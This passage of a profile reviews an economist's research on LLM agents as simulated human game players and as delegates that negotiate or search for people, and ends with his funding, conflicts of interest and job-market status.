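The agents did better than every rival on the main measure, although both theories predicted people's actual choice more often. The agents did better because they spread their probability more sensibly. Without the added random choice, 94% of people picked a number that at least one agent had also picked, while only 46% picked a number that the equilibrium allowed. The agents' lead over Nash equilibrium therefore depends heavily on the random share, falling from about 2.5 times with 5% random choice to 1.2 times with 30%.

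The agents' lead is smallest over the model in the bottom row of the table, which treats every number as equally likely. That model therefore beat GPT-4o's ordinary play and both theories. It beat the baseline by a factor of about 1.26, more than half of the agents' own advantage on the logarithmic scale. Much of the agents' improvement over the baseline could therefore come simply from not assigning a high probability to one number. The remaining factor of 1.22 is better evidence that the agents had captured something about how people play.

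It is also unclear how much of that was due to level-k theory. The agents given the theory were also told that they were humans with ordinary biases, and GPT-4o reasoned in writing before it chose. Neither was true of the baseline agents, and the large test included no agents with both of these features but without the theory.

Because the 1,490 games were drawn at random, the agents' average advantage in them can be used to estimate the average across all 883,320 games in the family, with a margin of error, just as a poll of randomly chosen voters estimates the opinion of everyone on the register. A small mistake made some kinds of game slightly more likely to be drawn, but the agents' advantage was similar across kinds. The estimate applies only to this family, in which two people each choose a number once, and not to bargaining, markets or repeated play. It is also an average, so the agents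 may still do badly in any particular game.

A researcher has to start again for a different family of games. Manning and Horton did this with Charness and Rabin's money-splitting games, using prompts that gave each agent a rating from 1 to 10 on traits such as concern for equality. The gain was smaller. In eight new three-player games with 494 people, the agents' average error was 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline. Agents rated on their love of the sitcom *New Girl*, their passion for taxidermy and their swimming ability did no better than the baseline.

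### Memory and human likeness

A language model's training data may include the results it is supposed to predict. Manning and Horton cite several papers on this problem, including Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan's *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2025) and Sarkar and Vafa's *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024). A strict guarantee would require test data that played no part in building the model, and nobody outside the developer can check that. Manning and Horton address the problem by collecting the human answers after the agents have played. This is convincing for the new games but not for the two variants from 2012, where the level-k wording might have prompted GPT-4o to reproduce Arad and Rubinstein's findings from its training data.

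Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, raise the same worry about famous games in general. They changed the numbers and bonuses in the 11–20 game so that the published solution no longer worked, and built a five-player version in which the right answer rises and falls from one level to the next. Four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, still reasoned accurately at up to ten levels when given a description of how their opponent thought. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past choices. This supports Manning and Horton's division of labour, in which the model does the reasoning and human data determine how many people reason at each level.

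A more basic objection is that language models don't behave like people. Gao, Lee, Burtch and Fazelpour raised it using the same game in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024). According to Manning and Horton, Gao and colleagues tried several models, varied the prompts, gave agents demographic traits and even trained models further, but the answers still clustered on 19. Manning and Horton accept this finding, which their own baseline reproduces. They argue that an age or an occupation gives a model no guidance about how to reason, and that one type of agent can't represent a mixed population. Their results support this argument for first moves in number games. But they chose the mixture of agents because it matched people's choices, so the match can't show that the agents reach those choices the way people do.

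The title of a 2025 paper by Henning, Camerer and others is blunter: *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*. *General Social Agents* has no answer to that, since its players never see what anyone else did. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gives a reason to expect trouble once they do. Teo had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play ten rounds of a game in which four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. People start by contributing about half their money and then gradually give less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, whatever the size of the model. Teo did not use a mixture fitted to human data, but a fixed mixture of types would not obviously fix the problem, because people change their behaviour as they learn about one another. (Manning's résumé lists a project in progress with Camerer on financial bubbles, with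 evidence from both simulations and the laboratory.)

### Newer models and rival methods

Every simulation in *General Social Agents* used GPT-4o. Manning and Horton say the method would work with any model, but they did not test another, and the baseline could be very different today. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes how 25 models play. In competitive games, the models play close to the theoretical recommendation. In games of cooperation, their behavior varies greatly by developer. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time.

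More capable models do not reliably play more like people. In a beauty contest, players try to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess. Perfect reasoners would all guess zero and people guess about 37, but leading models guessed around 18 in a study Teo cites. None of these papers reran the 1,500 games on a newer model. Their results suggest that a better reasoner could easily be a worse baseline, while Zhang and Sarkar's results suggest that it would follow level-k prompts more accurately. The advantage of fitted agents might therefore persist with a newer model, but researchers would need to check the weights again.

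Manning and Horton also acknowledge that their large test can show that the agents beat a rival model, but not how close they came to the best possible prediction. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels out the part that depends on how varied people's choices are, and three players per game are too few to estimate that part. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for 20 models, does estimate the smallest error a model could have, given the noise in the data, by resampling the human answers. The best model's error on each task was on average 4.6 times that minimum, so even the leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, were well short of it.

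In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested a rival method that does not use fitted prompts. It relies on decision models, a new kind of AI model that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing an answer. In 79 of 80 comparisons across seven roles from classic economic games, the four leading decision models came closer to the spread of human choices than the language models did. The language models were better at predicting the most common human answer. Saxena and colleagues did not give the language models a fitted mixture of types for these games, so the study shows a weakness of baseline agents that Manning and Horton's method is meant to correct. Nobody has yet compared the two methods directly.

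Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, instead tried to model how people think. Their program looks one move ahead and simulates about six games. It explained 81% of the variation in people's judgments of who would win 121 mostly unfamiliar board games, when noise in those judgments limited any model to about 82%. That is a much stronger fit than anything in *General Social Agents*, and the program's steps can be inspected. But Collins and colleagues had to build it for games played on a grid, whereas a language model needs only a description of the rules.

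In Manning's own follow-up, *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) move from predicting groups to describing individuals. They give a language model a short list of traits with levels from 1 to 5, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5", and look for the levels that best reproduce people's choices. They used 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from classic games. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match the choices closely. For each person who had played at least five roles, the researchers fitted the traits to all but one of that person's games and predicted the remaining one. For almost everyone, the predictions compared well with those of machine learning models trained on other people's choices in that game. Jackson and colleagues warn that the language model is a black box, so a person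 whose choices fit "Trust: 4 out of 5" is not necessarily trusting.

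## Agents that act for people, and Manning's present position

In the studies described so far, AI agents imitate people. Manning's second line of research is about agents that work for people, for example by negotiating a price or looking for a job. People have to tell these agents what they want, and his first experiments in this area measured how much the wording of those instructions matters.

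### Changing prompts for a better model

People may get better results from a better AI model because it does more with the same instructions, or because they learn to write different ones. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects in two preregistered experiments with 3,750 people. A first draft appeared in 2024, and *Information Systems Research* published the final version in April 2026. Manning led the design of the online procedure and survey, and was one of three authors who led the writing.

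The experiments used image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture. In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce one of 15 pictures. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt first. Participants did not know which one they were using. They had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the top fifth earned $8 on top of a $4 fee. The generator kept no memory of earlier attempts, so every prompt had to work on its own.

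A neural network called CLIP scored how closely each picture resembled the target. Because the same prompt can produce different pictures, the researchers generated ten for each prompt and averaged the scores. People using DALL-E 3 did better by 0.19 standard deviations and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much the new prompts had contributed, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. That splits the gain in two:

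Total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

Q is the average quality of the pictures. The first bracket is the gain from the model alone, 51% of the total, and the second is the gain from the changed prompts, 48%. The two shares don't add up to 100% because the researchers estimated them separately. On DALL-E 2, the DALL-E 3 users' prompts did no better than the old ones, so the extra detail helped only a model that could use it.

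In the summer of 2025, another 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs, including one for a family-owned Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Because there was no single correct logo, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared nearly 21 million pairs of pictures, and a standard statistical method turned its choices into scores. The prompts for DALL-E 3 were again about 25% longer, but this time the changes made little difference. The table converts both results to standard deviations.

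| Task | Total gain | From the model alone | From changed prompts | Share from changed prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a picture | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 48% |
| Designing a logo | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 7% (not significant) |

Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapting prompts matters most when a task has a fixed target. The table suggests another reason for the difference. Changed prompts contributed about half as much for logos as for copying, but the model contributed five times as much, so the share due to prompts fell mainly because DALL-E 3 was much better at logos. The estimates are also imprecise. Judging by the reported p-values, the true share could be anywhere from under a tenth to about nine-tenths for copying, and from zero to about a sixth for logos.

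The logo scores also depend on ratings from one small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers asked people to judge about 19,000 of the pairs, but on some briefs their agreement was no better than chance. That is a reasonable reason to use the model, but we still don't know whether a client would have noticed the improvement.

The part of the study closest to delegation is GPT-4's rewriting of people's requests before they reached DALL-E 3. An intermediary that embellishes a request does the most harm when the person knows exactly what they want. When people were copying a picture, the rewriting eliminated 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often by adding details that made the result less like the target. It made no clear difference for logos.

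The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. It sets quality at 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capability, s the user's skill and x the effort put into prompts. If each unit of effort costs k, the best amount of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs). This amount falls as the model improves whenever θs is more than about 2.7 times k, and Jahani and colleagues assume that k is close to zero. In a draft dated December 2025, they wrote that the amount rises, but in the published version they write only that effort "may change". If users cut back on effort, the second bracket becomes negative, so the theory does not predict the gain that the first experiment found. The experimental results don't rely on the theory, but they cover only one upgrade, between two image generators that are now old.

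### Bargaining with colored chips

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), including Manning and Horton, let language models make the decisions themselves. Crystal Qian works at Google DeepMind.

Three players trade chips in two, three or four colors, and each starts with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other color, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. The players take turns, and each makes three offers to swap some chips of one color for some of another. If both other players accept, the computer picks one at random. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents, the first can sell the second a blue chip for a green one, and the seller gains 30 cents and the buyer 40.

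Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people to play in groups of three. Each person played two games, for a total of 144 games, and received their gain from one of the two as a bonus. The researchers then gave the same starting positions and private values to AI agents, some running on GPT-4o and others on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A third kind of player, the Bayesian agent, was a conventional program written for this game. It keeps a list of the values the other players might have and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is its own profit multiplied by the chance that somebody accepts. After each reply, it crosses off the values that the reply rules out. For example, if a player refuses to give up a blue chip for a green one, the program rules out values below 50 cents for that player's blue chips.

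The researchers compared each group's total gain with the largest total possible if no one ended up worse off than at the start. The Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80% of that maximum, depending on the number of colors. People and GPT-4o reached 54% to 69%, and Gemini reached 42% to 45%. With three colors, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but traded differently. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and many later wrote that they had tried to be fair. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one and sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. They also traded chips away early and then had too few for better deals later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

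A group's total gain is a poor guide to whether an agent would represent someone well, because a person who sends an agent to negotiate cares about their own share. When one player makes an overly generous offer, the money goes to another player in the group, so three generous copies of GPT-4o can do well together. GPT-4o's generosity could lose money against a player that bargains hard, but Qian and colleagues never mixed different types of player in a group, so they could not measure how much. The Bayesian agents also benefited from playing one another. They assume that a player accepts any profitable trade, which was true of their copies but may not be true of people, who sometimes turn down lopsided offers.

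Both language models date from May 2024, and current ones may bargain quite differently. A more elaborate prompt, which had the model draft several offers and then choose among them, barely helped. The person instructing the agent may matter more. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and others in which people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated for them. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly, which suggests that some of the differences between people carry over to the agents they instruct.

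### *The Coasean Singularity?*

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that using a market takes time and money, because a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Economists call these transaction costs, and Coase used them to explain why companies exist. It makes sense to employ someone if hiring a contractor for every small job is too much trouble.

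*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for a book on the economics of transformative AI, argues that AI agents could reduce these costs dramatically. It presents no measurements of its own. Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak, Manning, Andrey Fradkin (who was working for Amazon at the time) and Horton contributed equally to the chapter.

*The Coasean Singularity?* starts from the observation that many transaction costs come from the time people spend. An agent can collect dozens of quotes at once, and it can start negotiating for a summer rental a year and a half ahead without getting bored. People may therefore use agents to save effort, even for decisions the agents make slightly worse. The paper predicts that agents will catch on first in markets where people already pay intermediaries, such as property and recruitment. Agents would also make it harder for companies to profit from customers' mistakes,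 such as choosing the wrong phone contract. Slides with the same title (Horton, Shahidi and colleagues, 2025) mention one exception, which is that some people enjoy running errands, as in Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes.

An agent also needs information about what its user wants. A person selling a house wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain. A buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, and probably can't list them all. Shahidi and colleagues treat getting this information as half of the alignment problem, and making sure the agent acts on it as the other half. Users might bring their own agent or use one the platform provides. The platform's agent would work more smoothly with the site but might steer users towards whatever earns the platform most.

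Cheap agents would also cause new problems. A job seeker can have an agent send a hundred tailored applications for almost nothing, but if everyone does this, employers can't tell who is really interested. Each applicant acts sensibly, but the market works worse for all of them, which economists call congestion. Identity is another problem, because one person could run many agents that pose as different people or click on advertisements meant for humans. Sellers might respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare.

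For the identity problem, the authors discuss digital IDs and "proof of personhood", such as the World Foundation's iris scans, which aim to show that each account belongs to a different human. For congestion, they suggest charging for actions that used to be free. A social network could charge for each post, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge agents for reading their pages. Such fees are themselves transaction costs, so they bring back some of what the agents removed, but the money goes to someone, while the time spent writing a cover letter is lost.

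Their most ambitious proposal is to use agents to run markets that are currently impractical. In the deferred acceptance method, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, job seekers apply to their favorite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until the applications stop. At the end, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they have. The method requires everyone to rank their options, and nobody can rank thousands of jobs. An agent might produce the ranking from a paragraph about what the person likes. Agents could also ask awkward questions. If every applicant's agent always asks about maternity leave, the employer learns nothing about any one applicant from the question.

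Much of the optimism depends on agents being rational. Shahidi and colleagues expect such agents to ignore most advertising and the nudges that websites use on people. Manning's research gives some reason to doubt this. The models in the *Homo silicus* road-safety experiment leaned towards the status quo, a bias that websites could exploit. GPT-4o's giveaways in the chip game don't look like tireless bargaining either. Better models may fix both faults, but sellers will also be learning how to influence the agents. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave the net effect on welfare open.

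David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, published a reply, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*. He finds the chapter convincing about the early stages, when agents help with things people already do. He expects large gains later from transactions too small to be worth a person's attention, such as content sold for a fraction of a cent. He also thinks businesses' agents deserve as much attention as consumers' agents. He argues that if large platforms stop outside agents from communicating with their own, customers will stay locked in and many of the promised benefits will not arrive.

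Rothschild also objects to judging agents against an all-knowing ideal. People buying a house often have only a vague idea of what they want, so an agent that guesses imperfectly may still do better than they would alone. Comparing the agent with an unaided buyer is fair when the agent draws up a shortlist. He wants more caution when the agent can sign the contract, because its mistakes do more harm.

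The chapter ends with a short discussion of regulation. Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to protect access to essential infrastructure and to require agents to be able to work across platforms, but they warn that too much regulation could slow useful applications. They leave open who should pay when an agent causes harm, and describe the European Union's 2024 directive, which extends product liability to software, as the most advanced attempt to answer that question. They set artificial superintelligence aside in a footnote.

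### Public statements, funding and present role

In the December 2025 interview with MIT News, Manning says of simulation, "This isn't about replacing human insight, but amplifying it." He expects AI to do the computation while scientists choose the questions, develop theory and interpret the results. He is excited that research might come closer to keeping pace with changes in the economy. Whether it does will depend on how often simulations need checking, since *General Social Agents* still required thousands of paid participants. He also asks what will happen when AI makes many of our decisions, but doesn't offer an answer. He doesn't discuss AI risk, safety or regulation in the interview.

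Manning's online curriculum vitae listed $483,325 in grants as of April 2026. The largest was $193,325 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, for research on AI at work. Schmidt Sciences gave another $10,000. OpenAI and an MIT consortium on generative AI awarded $180,000 to Manning and Horton jointly. Emergent Ventures, the grant program that Tyler Cowen runs, gave $50,000 in 2024 and another $50,000 in 2025.

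OpenAI makes most of the models in Manning's experiments, although some findings, such as GPT-4o's poor imitation of human players, are unfavorable to the company. His financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes simulation software, is more directly related to the research, because he stands to gain if researchers come to trust such simulations. The chip-trading study also used Expected Parrot's open-source library, EDSL.

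Several unfinished projects follow from the work on delegation. With Rusak and Horton, Manning is studying how AI can learn people's tastes on a large scale, which the matching proposal would require. With Alex Moehring, he is looking at what happens when agents choose people's news. Another project with Horton is titled "Recapitulating all of Experimental Economics with AI Agents". He is also working with Duckworth, Camerer and others on designing better nudges for mathematics education, returning to the subject of the teacher emails.

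Manning told MIT News that he hopes to join the faculty of a business school. The 2026–27 academic year is his fifth as a doctoral student, a common time for economists to look for a first job. In late August 2026, the MIT Sloan profile by Loebig still called him a PhD candidate. By December, no appointment or job market paper (the study a new economist sends to prospective employers) had been found.
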